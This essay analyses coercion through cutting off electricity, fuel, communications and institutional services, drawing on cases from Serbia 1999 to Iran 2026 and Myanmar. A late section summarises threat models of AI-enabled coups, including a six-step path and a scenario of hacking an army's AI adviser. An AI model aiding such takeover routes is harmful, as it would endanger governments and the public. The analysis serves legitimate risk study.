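The first figure comes from 19 successes and 34 failures, as quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). With so few cases, moving three from one group to the other would change the rate to 30% or 42%. Sechser's figure counts every target that complied fully. In later work with Matthew Fuhrmann, he excluded cases in which the sender first had to use serious force, and the rate fell to about 30%.

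Success rates also depend on which disputes end up in the data. A government that expects to lose may give way privately before anyone makes a public threat, and researchers never see the case. That would make threats look less effective than they are. But the side making threats chooses when to make them and presumably avoids many that it expects to fail, which would have the opposite effect.

The rate for cyberattacks is the hardest to compare with the others. Many of the operations were espionage, so the target may never have received a demand. Valeriano and colleagues also argue that cyber operations work best when combined with other pressure, which makes it hard to tell what the hacking contributed.

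Criminals have often done better than states at this kind of coercion. Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and offer a key for a fixed sum. Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million in 2021, far less than a long shutdown would have cost it. One company's managers could make the decision, and gangs that want future victims to pay have a reason to hand over working keys. But the gang demanded money, and a company that pays can go back to running its business as before.

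### Attacks on electricity before 1999

The most direct study of power cuts in war is *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994) by Thomas Griffith, then a US Air Force major. Griffith examined four reasons for attacking a grid: to break civilian morale, to put pressure on leaders, to hamper military operations and to reduce arms production. He found a sound case only for reducing arms production, and only in a long war against a country that makes its own weapons and gets no outside help.

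In June 1952 American aircraft bombed North Korea's hydroelectric plants and cut off most of the country's electricity for about two weeks. The armistice talks continued for another year. In the late 1960s the United States destroyed most of North Vietnam's generating capacity, but the country needed little electricity and brought in diesel generators for its most important users.

Griffith writes that the main purpose of attacking Iraq's electricity supply in 1991 was to paralyse the leadership rather than to stop production. This attempt at incapacitation was at best partly successful, because Iraq's government and army had backup power. Iraq began leaving Kuwait only after the ground offensive started. The blackout also stopped water and sewage treatment in the cities, which seriously harmed public health after the war.

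### Serbia in 1999

The best example of successful coercion without an invasion is NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. President Slobodan Milosevic's forces were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels in the Serbian province of Kosovo and driving civilians from their homes. Talks at Rambouillet in France failed, and NATO started bombing on 24 March 1999. Milosevic accepted NATO's main demands on 3 June, and the bombing stopped a week later, after 78 days.

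*The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer, 2001), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US military, explains why Milosevic held out at first. He thought that accepting the Rambouillet terms would endanger his rule (a very high K). He also expected the bombing to stay limited (a low c × T) and thought he could force NATO to offer better terms.

Early in NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, Serbian anger at the attacks helped Slobodan Milošević. Serbs held open-air concerts in Belgrade and stood on bridges wearing paper targets. NATO members disagreed about how heavily to bomb, and the campaign was failing to stop Serbian forces in Kosovo from driving out around 850,000 Albanians.

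In early May, NATO dropped graphite bombs that cut power to about 70% of Serbia, but engineers restored much of it within a day or so. Later that month, NATO bombed power plants and substations with explosives, causing longer outages that also stopped Belgrade's water pumps. It had already been bombing bridges, refineries and factories, including some that belonged to Milosevic's associates. Families of army reservists protested in several towns and demanded that their men come home.

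Hosmer argues that this growing damage made both the public and officials keener to end the war, but that fear of what would come next was decisive. On 2 June the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, and Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, brought NATO's terms to Belgrade. Milosevic believed that if he refused, NATO would bomb far more destructively and he might lose power, and this belief mattered more than whether NATO would actually have done so.

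By then Yugoslavia also had less to lose by conceding. The Rambouillet text would have let NATO troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia and provided for a decision on Kosovo's future after three years, taking account of the will of its people. The June terms confined the foreign troops to Kosovo, put the mission under the United Nations and reaffirmed Yugoslav sovereignty over the province. In the numerical example, at a q of 0.5, reducing K from 40 to 25 makes the target yield without any added hardship.

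Several other factors may explain why Milosevic gave in. By late May NATO was openly discussing a ground invasion and had approved a larger force for the region, so he may have feared an invasion as well as more bombing. Albanian rebels had launched an offensive near the border, though the Yugoslav army was still largely intact when it withdrew. Russia had been Milosevic's most powerful supporter, but once Chernomyrdin delivered NATO's terms in person, Milosevic could no longer hope that Russia would save him.

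Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* proposes that Milosevic was trying to cheat, and agreed because Russian troops were going to occupy north-eastern Kosovo and keep it for Serbia. A Russian column did reach the airport at Pristina, the provincial capital, before NATO's troops on 12 June, but Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania refused to let reinforcements fly over. By then the Serbian forces were retreating on open roads and could not safely turn back. If this is right, Milosevic thought he was giving up much less than he was.

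These explanations are compatible, and without honest testimony from Milosevic nobody can say how much each contributed. Still, air attacks and the fear of more must have mattered a good deal, since NATO never invaded and the Yugoslav army was not beaten. This case is better evidence for punishment than any other here.

NATO's bombing in 1999 persuaded Slobodan Milošević to withdraw his army from Kosovo, but the conditions were unusual. Nineteen countries attacked Yugoslavia, a small, isolated state that could hardly hit back, and they asked its ruler to give up a province rather than power. As soon as he agreed, NATO started sending tens of thousands of troops into Kosovo, because governing the province took soldiers and police on the ground.

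### Threats against Iran's power plants

After the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. On 21 March President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants, beginning with the largest, unless it fully reopened the strait within 48 hours.

ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that Trump postponed his threatened strikes on Iran for five days and then for another ten. Iran replied that it would fully reopen the strait only if it was compensated for war damage, and it kept striking energy sites in neighbouring Gulf states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Issues Ultimatum to Hit Iran Power Plants After Rescue* (2026). On 7 April Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". He announced a two-week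 ceasefire that evening, about 90 minutes before his deadline.

Whether this counts as a success is disputed. The White House said American military strength had created "maximum leverage", and Iran did agree to reopen the strait. But Madhani, Weissert and Boak (2026), in *How Trump went from threatening Iran's annihilation*, report that the plan let Iran and Oman charge ships for using a waterway that had always been free. Senator Chris Murphy called it a historic victory for Iran. Over the next two days there was little sign that ships were moving freely again, and the United States began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April.

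The two presidents signed a memorandum on ending the war in June, but fighting resumed on 8 July and the threats returned. AFP's *Trump threatens to hit Iran power plants next week if no deal* (2026) quotes Trump promising on 14 July to knock out every power plant and bridge unless Iran negotiated. Later that month Iran rejected a ceasefire proposal, and Trump said it had not "received enough pain yet" (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Weighs ‘Massive Attack’ as Iran Rejects Cease-Fire Proposal*). On 31 July CBS News' *U.S., Israel preparing to bombard energy-related targets in Iran, sources say* (2026) described plans for strikes that weekend. Trump called off the strikes late on Saturday.

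By then ABC News had counted seven threats of this kind and concluded, "So far it hasn't worked." Days later, Ben Ari (2026), in *The US concession on Hormuz, Iran's threat and the wait for Mojtaba*, cited Gulf sources who said the United States had itself made a significant concession over control of the Strait of Hormuz. Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) also reported that Washington seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait.

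That did not produce a settlement either. Hafezi (2026), in *Iran threatens to go on offensive in Strait of Hormuz*, reported that the talks were deadlocked by 17 August and that an Iranian official had announced a "fully offensive" policy. In October the Russian agency RIA Novosti, citing CNN, reported that Trump had ordered new plans for strikes on Iranian energy sites.

When the sender has only made a threat, the target also has to estimate p, the chance that the sender will carry it out. Even if conceding were certain to prevent the attack, the target would be better off conceding only if p × c × T exceeded K. With the earlier numbers, p would have to be above two-thirds. Weeks of strikes had already shown Iran that the United States could bomb it, but each cancelled deadline gave Iran a reason to lower its estimate of the chance that the power plants would be attacked.

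The expected damage may also have been smaller than Trump's words suggested. Knox (2026), in *Where are Iran's most important power plants?*, describes Iran's grid as one of the most decentralised in the world, though repeated strikes could still do serious harm. Iran could also retaliate in ways Serbia could not, and it threatened to attack critical infrastructure in the Gulf if the United States struck. This made Trump's threat riskier to carry out and gave another reason to doubt it.

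Iran also had grounds for a low q. In the summer of 2025 the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to bomb Iran, and he bombed it before that period ended. An Iranian leader could conclude that defying a deadline might bring no attack and that negotiating might not prevent one. *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington's biggest dilemma* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, makes this point and questions whether Washington would honour another agreement. Iran has an interest in saying so, but the doubt is reasonable.

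K was not small either, because Iran would first have had to give up its closure of the strait, which was its best means of pressure. Seizing the strait would have required ground forces. Ben Connable, a retired Marine intelligence officer quoted by Madhani and colleagues, thought the United States would have to hold about 600 kilometres of Iranian territory with 30,000 to 45,000 troops, perhaps for 20 years.

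The United States has since relied on its blockade and on protecting ships. On 3 December Trump praised the blockade for working "without even using major force", according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. A day later Iran's top security official said Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The article also reports that the US military had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, although tankers were still coming under attack. Getting oil out this way does not require Iran's agreement.

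### Could AI make a cut-off more persuasive?

AI could affect every term in the condition except perhaps K. It might raise c for decision-makers by identifying, from company records, payments and travel, which services they and their allies depend on. A sender could then disconnect a minister's businesses without cutting off the surrounding city. Financial sanctions on a government's rich supporters are already used for this purpose, with mixed results, partly because a ruler's friends may depend on him more than he depends on them.

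A narrow cut-off could last longer, since the sender would lose less tax revenue and anger fewer people whose support it needs. If the target expects the cut-off to last 60 days rather than 30, its loss rises to 120, and it should yield even if q is 0.5. But a narrow cut-off is easier to get round. A family without power can run a cable from the flat next door, and a blocked company can trade through another one.

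The largest change would probably come from making each household's electricity supply depend on its own obedience. Many electricity meters already let the operator disconnect and reconnect a home remotely. Software could check whether a particular person had paid a tax or gone to work, and restore the supply within minutes. Each household would then have a reason to obey regardless of what its neighbours did, which a city-wide blackout cannot provide.

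Mistakes would weaken this effect. If the software wrongly left one in five obedient households disconnected, nobody who knew that would put q above 0.8. Some demands are also much easier to check than others. Tax payments appear in a database, but the sender can find out who stayed away from a protest only with surveillance that works, and people must also believe that it works.

A target may be able to undo a reversible cut-off quickly. The graphite bombs used against Serbia in early May did little permanent damage, so Serbian engineers soon restored power. A sender who controlled the meters would avoid this problem at first, because the target could not restore power by cleaning the equipment and restarting it. But the target could also use AI to ration supplies, plan repairs or find another supplier, all of which would reduce the hardship.

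### Why a stronger sender can be harder to trust

A sender that can restore power instantly can also cut it again instantly to back a second demand. Suppose the target in the original example has a q of 0.8, so that conceding avoids a loss of 48 but causes a loss of 40. If the target expects a one-in-four chance of a second demand that would cause the same loss as the first, conceding causes an average loss of 50. That is more than the 48 it avoids, so the target should hold out.

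Sechser developed this argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). He pointed out that states usually threaten much weaker ones, yet the threats often fail. He argued that this is partly because a weak state facing a powerful neighbour expects more demands and wants a reputation for resisting them. The powerful state could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but it may not realise how much is needed.

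His main example is Finland. In autumn 1939 the Soviet Union demanded Finnish territory near Leningrad and offered a larger area elsewhere in exchange. Finland refused, although it had fewer than 4 million people and the Soviet Union had about 170 million. The Soviet Union invaded, and Finland lost more land than Stalin had originally asked for but stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet military bases that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

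Threats by nuclear powers show a similar pattern. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that these threats succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 32% for threats by states without nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that targets fear further demands. Another is that few targets would believe a state would use nuclear weapons over a minor dispute. But the figures are evidence against the idea that a greater ability to hurt a target always makes it more likely to comply.

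A sender could try to earn trust by publishing a rule under which software reconnects anyone who complies. But if the sender runs the software, it can change the rule the next day, so the promise is no more credible than the sender's word. The promise would be more convincing if a court or an independent operator controlled the switch and could refuse a second cut-off, but the sender would then have to give up some of the control that made its threat effective.

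## Using cut-offs against courts, ministries and rival authorities

A court or ministry may have only a few hundred staff, and it can do little without email, files, payroll and a bank account, so a sender can paralyse it by cutting these off, without blacking out a city or angering millions of bystanders. An institution also has a head who can answer a demand, as de Gaulle could for his army.

A court that is cut off can move to another building and write its judgments on paper, and a government can declare an emergency, order suppliers to serve it first and ask allies for help. Institutions also depend on other people to carry out their decisions. Bailiffs enforce a court's judgments, and banks pay out on a finance ministry's instructions. A cut-off can stop a court from issuing judgments, but a sender who wants particular judgments needs judges to sign them and bailiffs to accept them.

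In April 2022 the criminal gang Conti locked the files of Costa Rica's finance ministry and attacked other government bodies, disabling tax and customs systems for weeks. It demanded $10 million, later $20 million, and urged Costa Ricans to overthrow their government if it refused to pay. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on taking office and did not pay. The ministry's staff continued to take orders from him during the disruption.

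### Northern Ireland's power workers, 1974

In January 1974 Northern Ireland got an executive in which unionists, mostly Protestants who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, shared power with Irish nationalists. The Sunningdale Agreement, which set out the plan, also proposed a Council of Ireland with the Irish Republic. Many unionists saw this as a step towards a united Ireland. In February, opponents of the agreement won 11 of the region's 12 seats in the British parliament, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*.

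The Ulster Workers' Council (UWC), a group of Protestant trade unionists, called a general strike from 15 May to demand new elections to the regional assembly. Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* records that many people went to work as usual that morning. By the evening, power workers who supported the strike had cut generation, factories had sent staff home, and hijacked vehicles were blocking roads.

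The Ulster Defence Association (UDA), a large Protestant paramilitary group, committed its members to the strike on the first day. According to History Ireland, the strike committee was made up of workers, politicians and paramilitaries, and it mostly left roadblocks and intimidation to the paramilitaries so that the others could deny responsibility. The police and army did little about the roadblocks at first.

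The UWC could not target its power cuts precisely. It wanted to stop industry while keeping homes and farms supplied, but farms were scattered across the whole network, and engineers could not supply them without energising all of it. The Department of Commerce's *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974), an official review written that July, puts the load at about 40% of normal. Outside Belfast, the power was off for more than half the day.

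Petrol was much easier to direct, because someone decides where each tanker goes. The UWC had influence over the drivers and issued permits to users it considered essential. It often chose poorly, for example giving farmers fuel but making no provision for producing and moving animal feed. People in responsible jobs then explained the economy to the strikers and helped them improve the list of essential users. The Department of Commerce concluded that people's willingness to ask the UWC for petrol had established its authority, and that this help had made it look competent.

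The government could not run the power stations with soldiers alone. The army could fill the less skilled jobs at 48 hours' notice, but the emergency plan also needed the technical managers, and those at the Belfast and Ballylumford stations signed a declaration that they would stop work if troops came in. At Coolkeeragh, near Derry, about 40% of the staff were still turning up. The minister of commerce, John Hume, had been warned that Ballylumford would close completely if the Coolkeeragh staff were allowed to work, according to Phoenix's *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*.

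On 22 May the executive offered to postpone parts of the agreement until 1977. The strikers refused, and that night the remaining manual workers walked out of Ballylumford, which was generating most of the power still available. On 27 May soldiers took over 21 petrol stations, and the UWC responded by withdrawing its help with essential services.

By 28 May a total blackout was close and the sewerage system was failing. Brian Faulkner, the head of the executive, asked the British government to talk to the strikers. Merlyn Rees, the minister responsible for Northern Ireland, refused, and Faulkner and his unionist colleagues resigned. The executive could not continue without them because it had to include both communities.

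The strike brought down Northern Ireland's government, but its leaders did not get the elections they had demanded or control of the government that followed. Support for the strike began to collapse once Faulkner had gone, and they called it off the next day. Power passed to London, which had refused throughout to negotiate with them.

Three years later the UDA backed another strike, led by the unionist politician Ian Paisley, for tougher security and a return to majority rule. Workers at Ballylumford, who controlled about two-thirds of the electricity supply, refused to join. Lynn and Melaugh, in *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)*, report that police removed about 300 roadblocks in the first three days and that three people died during the strike. Much of industry kept operating, and the organisers called off the strike on 13 May.

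The comparison suggests that roadblocks and intimidation could not have brought down the executive in 1974 without the power workers. But other things had also changed by the later strike. Phoenix reports in *Determined planning to defeat Paisley* that officials blamed its failure mainly on the lack of a single clear aim. They also thought that people were more afraid of losing their jobs and that the security forces had supported the public more consistently. Neither strike shows what the power workers could have achieved without paramilitaries.

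### Gaza's electricity, 2017

Hamas, the Islamist movement, seized Gaza in 2007 from forces loyal to the Palestinian Authority (PA), which runs parts of the West Bank. The PA kept paying for many of Gaza's services, including electricity from Israel. In March 2017 Hamas set up a committee to administer the territory. The PA's president, Mahmoud Abbas, demanded that Hamas dissolve the committee, let the PA govern in Gaza and agree to elections, according to the Washington Institute's *The Hamas Announcement*.

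Abbas cut the pay of PA employees in Gaza, restricted medical referrals and reduced the PA's payments for Israeli electricity. Israel lowered its supply from 120 to 72 megawatts between 19 and 22 June. The PA had no forces in Gaza, but it did not need any because Israel's electricity company made the cut.

Egypt undid most of the effect almost at once by sending diesel to Gaza's only power plant, which had been shut since April in a dispute over fuel and taxes. The restarted plant produced 55 megawatts, slightly more than the 48 that Israel had withdrawn, according to the *Protection of Civilians Report* (2017) from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. Gaza still had only about four hours of electricity a day, roughly what it had before the June cut. OCHA's *The humanitarian impact of the internal Palestinian divide on the Gaza Strip* (2017) reports that most families got piped water for six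 to eight hours once every four days.

Abbas hoped that the hardship would turn Gazans against Hamas, but Ynet reported that they did not protest against the group. On 17 September Hamas dissolved the committee and invited the PA's cabinet to Gaza. Under an October agreement, the PA was to take over a border crossing on 1 November and resume governing on 1 December, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017).

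This was a real concession, though the power cuts may not have been the main cause. Abbas was applying several other kinds of pressure, and Egypt, whose fuel Hamas needed, had brokered the deal. Hamas also kept its police and military wing. More than a year later, Crisis Group's *Rebuilding the Gaza Ceasefire* (2018) described Hamas as still ruling Gaza, with talks stuck over its refusal to disarm. PA officials feared that their return would only bring in money for Hamas to use.

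Israel restored the supply at the PA's request on 7 January 2018 (Al-Monitor, 2018), 112 days after Hamas had dissolved the committee. Abbas could say that Hamas had met only one of his conditions. But Hamas had waited months for the electricity to return after making a concession, which gave it a reason to doubt that a larger one would bring lasting relief.

Hamas lost little by giving up the committee, since it could set up another one, but giving up its weapons would have left it unable to defend itself against its rivals. No armed force tried to disarm Hamas in 2017, and it kept its weapons even though Gaza had only four hours of electricity a day.

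### Libya's oil and central bank, 2024

In 2024 Libya had one government in Tripoli and another in the east. Forces under Khalifa Haftar, the dominant commander in the east, controlled most of the large oilfields and export terminals. Oil revenue went to the central bank in Tripoli, which paid public salaries on both sides.

On 18 August 2024 the Presidential Council in Tripoli moved to replace the governor of the Central Bank of Libya, Sadiq al-Kabir. The same day armed men kidnapped the bank's head of information technology, and the bank suspended its operations until they released him. On 26 August a team acting for the council took over the bank's headquarters. The eastern government announced that it was closing the oilfields and terminals, and its leaders demanded that Kabir be reinstated. He left the country, saying armed groups were threatening him and his staff.

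Oil output fell from about 1.2 million barrels a day to roughly half that within days. The new managers held the central bank's building, but many foreign banks stopped dealing with the bank. In late September UN mediators helped the two sides agree on a different governor, Naji Issa, and the oilfields reopened on 3 October after a 38-day shutdown.

The shutdown partly succeeded. Kabir did not get his job back, but the council had to give up its own choice of governor. The loss of 600,000 barrels a day for 38 days, at about $75 a barrel, delayed or eliminated around $1.7 billion in income. Part of this would have paid salaries in the east, so the side that closed the fields could not have held out indefinitely either. Haftar's control of the oilfields made the closure possible, and armed groups also mobilised in Tripoli during the dispute.

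The council took control of the central bank's headquarters but did not gain a working central bank, because a payment abroad requires a foreign bank to accept the authority of the person ordering it.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Companies can now use cut-offs against an army, as Truman did against de Gaulle's. About an hour before Russia's invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled satellite modems that the Ukrainian army used. Ukraine asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, for the company's Starlink satellite internet, and he switched it on within hours. Starlink soon became the army's main link for directing drones and artillery, which gave SpaceX influence over where Ukraine could fight.

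In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk for Starlink coverage near Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. Musk refused, saying that he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had turned off existing coverage, then corrected this to say that SpaceX had never enabled it there.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink service in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. According to its sources, at least 100 terminals lost service and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, the shutdown delayed the operation but did not stop Ukraine from taking the town that November.

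SpaceX later used its control against Russian units, which had been getting terminals through smugglers. In February 2026 it limited service in Ukraine to terminals that Ukrainian officials had approved. Many Russian units lost their connections, and Ukrainian troops counterattacked in the south that month, though it is hard to say how much the lockout helped them.

In all of these cases the supplier limited what an army could do, which is incapacitation rather than coercion. Reuters also reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals agreement in early 2025. That would have been a coercive threat, but Musk denied the report. By the time Ukraine signed a revised agreement in April, it had also gone through a suspension of American arms and intelligence.

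### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Many commentators took this to mean that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The statement confirms that Khan lost his account but does not specify who disconnected it or who decided to do so.

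After Khan lost his email, the court had reason to fear something far more serious, such as the whole court losing its files. In July its judges refused to withdraw the warrants, and that autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. The effect of the lockout on Khan's work is hard to judge because he had gone on leave in May during an investigation into alleged misconduct.

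An institution may respond to a supplier's power by finding another supplier. Ukraine's army is much more exposed to this pressure than the court, because replacing thousands of satellites could take many years, while changing office software takes months.

### What an AI-assisted group might do

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest argument that AI could let a small group take over a state. The paper, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, discusses systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

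One of the main concerns is exclusive access. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, and they may keep their most dangerous models to themselves. AI could also replace the researchers who now need to use these models, leaving access to a few executives or officials. Those people could then use the models to find weaknesses in many networks at once, while defenders had to rely on weaker systems.

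Davidson and his co-authors mainly describe routes to power that use military force. A group could hack the armed robots and drones of a largely automated army, disabling some and commanding the rest, or it could secretly build its own. They point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Their argument is about replacing soldiers with machines, and it does not show that a group could rule by controlling electricity and water.

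In one of their short scenarios, a head of state secretly orders a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and uses the attack to justify emergency powers. By then he has used AI to help him win elections by large margins and is using it to watch and prosecute his opponents.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes a less dramatic path. It appeared the month after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. The path has six steps:

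1. A small group gets early or privileged access to AI with advanced hacking skills.
2. It finds weaknesses in politically important infrastructure.
3. It times the disruption to an electoral, constitutional, military or succession crisis.
4. Institutions struggle to coordinate, and the public loses trust in them.
5. The group uses its existing political, bureaucratic or security ties to claim authority.
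6. Defenders respond poorly because only some of them have the skills and information they need.

The post argues that Mythos made the first three steps more plausible. That seems right, and models have become better at simulated attacks since then. The timing also suits cyberattacks, because even a short outage could matter on the night of a disputed election.

Success depends mostly on the fifth step, and better hacking does little to help with it. In the discussion under the post, a commenter who identifies as a hacker says that the break-in is rarely the decisive act. In the same discussion, the author suggests that the countries most at risk might be those with weak governments, infrastructure that depends on a few critical points, and poor civilian control of the army.

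Suppose AI raises a group's chance of paralysing a government at the right moment from 10% to 80%, and the chance that officials and police then accept the group's authority is 5%. The group's chance of taking power rises from 0.5% to 4%. An eightfold increase in the risk of a successful coup would be very serious, but 19 out of 20 groups that paralysed the government would still fail to take it over.

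### From paralysis to obedience

The officials of a paralysed institution might give in to get their systems back. The condition for yielding in the previous section applies to them, and K can be very high, since a judge who sells a ruling may go to prison. Coercing a court or ministry also requires secrecy, because if the public learns that a judge ruled under threat, a higher court can overturn the ruling and the police may ignore it. The sender therefore has to make its threat clear to the judge while hiding it from everyone else, which is hard if the courthouse has visibly stopped working.

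A group can also take over the institution's work, as the UWC did when it issued petrol permits. A group that disabled a ministry's payment system could offer a working one and decide who got paid. But it would have to identify itself to its users, and the police could then arrest its members. The UWC ran its permit system from a house in east Belfast whose address was widely known. It could do so because it had substantial public support and armed allies, and the government was reluctant to confront it.

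A head of government doesn't need most of these cut-offs, because officials and police already take his orders. Hitler was already chancellor when the German parliament building burned in February 1933, and his government suspended civil liberties the next day. Hermann Göring, the Nazi minister who controlled the Prussian police, had enrolled tens of thousands of Nazi paramilitaries as auxiliary police. An AI-assisted blackout could provide a similar pretext, but the government would still need people to make arrests.

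Plotters without such a position have to persuade soldiers and officials that they have already won. The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem in which each officer wants to end up on the winning side. Controlling communications can help plotters a great deal with this, but cutting them off may not. In July 2016, Turkish soldiers made a state television presenter announce that the army had taken power. President Recep Tayyip Erdogan then appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to go out into the streets, and the coup had failed by morning.

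Cutting every channel would have stopped Erdogan's call, but also the plotters' announcement. Officers who hear nothing may well wait for orders from the commanders they know. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters avoid this problem by hacking an AI adviser that most of the army uses, so that it tells every officer at once that the coup has broad support. This would work only if the officers relied heavily on one system and had no quick way to check its advice with each other.

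Automating a ministry could remove some of the staff who might refuse an intruder's orders. If software approved payments and issued permits without a clerk, an intruder who controlled it could give orders in the ministry's name and would have no reason to paralyse the ministry. People and institutions outside the ministry would still have to accept those orders. Banks can decline to deal with an institution when they doubt who is in charge of it, as the new managers of Libya's central bank discovered.

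## How many people a cut-off takes, and how AI could reduce the number

A cut-off needs people for four tasks. Someone has to order it and operate the switches. Someone has to run whatever the sender wants to keep on, such as its own offices and its police force's phones. The sender also needs people to stop others from repairing the service or getting round the cut-off, and people to make the target obey.

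AI could replace many of these people, and the effect would depend on which ones it replaced. In the cases below, some workers could do little more than delay an order, while others deprived a government of revenue for more than a year.

### Orders to switch off

On 8 January 2026 Iran's authorities ordered phone companies to join the nationwide shutdown. Bloomberg's *MTN’s Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Irancell's chief executive, Alireza Rafiei, took about two hours to block phone calls. Irancell is Iran's second-largest mobile operator, with about 70 million active SIM cards. The state controlled parts of the internet infrastructure directly, but it needed the company's help to switch off Irancell's domestic network.

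Irancell's majority shareholders, who have ties to the security forces, replaced Rafiei with a military veteran. They did not tell MTN, the South African company that owns the other 49%. ITWeb reports that MTN's chief executive later called the replacement unilateral and said MTN had no insight into the network's daily operations.

Whether Rafiei meant to refuse is unclear. CTV News' *CEO of Iranian telecom operator fired for failing to block internet* quotes the Iranian news agency Fars as saying that Irancell had disobeyed orders. But Filter Watch, a project of the Miaan Group, cites industry insiders who say that Rafiei disagreed only about the technical method. Amir Rashidi, a cybersecurity expert at the group, told L'Orient Today, in *Internet in Iran*, that the delay was probably an hour to an hour and a half. By any of these accounts, the head of a very large phone company held up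 part of a shutdown for two hours at most and lost his job, and his staff knew this when the wartime shutdown began seven weeks later.

Myanmar's military sent armed soldiers to shut down the internet instead of waiting to see whether telecom staff would obey. On the night of the coup in February 2021, soldiers with rifles and wire cutters entered data centres in several cities and ordered technicians to switch it off. They also cut wires without knowing what the wires were for, according to a New York Times report in The Japan Times (2021). Reuters' *How Myanmar’s military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021) adds that employees at one site resisted and that soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors.

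The soldiers had to visit these sites because Myanmar apparently had no central switch. The Internet Society's *National shutdown* notes that providers lost service at different times and to different degrees that night. Most of the internet was back within hours, and the military then began ordering nightly shutdowns. Executives at two foreign-owned operators protested, and officials threatened their licences. An industry source told Reuters that companies obeyed because otherwise soldiers "can just come in with guns and cut the wires".

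Refusal by staff is a weak defence against a crude cut-off because turning something off takes little skill. If one technician refuses, a colleague might do it, and if nobody will, a soldier can cut the cable. A selective cut-off, such as disconnecting protesters while leaving the banks online, is much harder to carry out when staff refuse, because a soldier cannot do it by cutting cables.

### The strike at Myanmar's power utilities

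Workers have more influence over a service that the government wants to keep running. After the coup, many of Myanmar's electricity workers joined the Civil Disobedience Movement, a mass strike by public employees. Asia Times' *When the lights go out in Myanmar* (2021) quotes local estimates that between half and three-quarters of the electricity ministry's workers were on strike. The strikers included nearly all the junior staff at the two main dispatch centres, which balance the national grid.

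The strike was strongest in the township offices that read meters, issue bills and take payments, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Unpaid power bills put junta finances on the line*. In one Mandalay office, only four of the 97 staff stayed at work. The strikers wanted to deprive the military of revenue without cutting off people's power. A Yangon meter reader said he and his colleagues were still ready to deal with breakdowns.

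The grid kept working for most of that spring. Asia Times connects unexplained nationwide blackouts on 5 and 31 March with the strike and boycott, but Myanmar had often been short of power before. A few senior engineers apparently kept the dispatch centres going, and closed factories had reduced demand. By early May the ministry had dismissed 3,712 people, according to a list Frontier Myanmar could only partly confirm. Two-thirds of them worked for the enterprises that sell electricity. New employees then began delivering bills, mainly in townships under martial law.

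### Timothy Mitchell on coal and democracy

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that the power to stop energy supplies helped workers in Europe and North America win the vote and better social protection. By the late 19th century, industrial countries depended on coal, which travelled from a few coalfields along a few railways and canals, so miners, railwaymen and dockers could stop much of the economy. Miners also worked underground, away from their managers, and were used to making their own decisions. Mitchell notes that between 1881 and 1905 American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries.

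In his account, oil weakened this power. Oil needed fewer workers for the energy it supplied, and most of them worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines and pumps did work that railwaymen had done for coal, and a tanker could go to another port if dockers struck. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal unions.

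Control of coal was not enough on its own. German miners held huge strikes in 1889 and 1905, but their government did not answer to parliament until Germany was losing the First World War. In Britain's general strike of 1926, the government used coal stocks, volunteers and troops to keep essential supplies moving, and union leaders gave up after nine days. Oil workers could also be powerful, as in late 1978, when strikes cut Iran's output from about 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million and helped bring down the shah.

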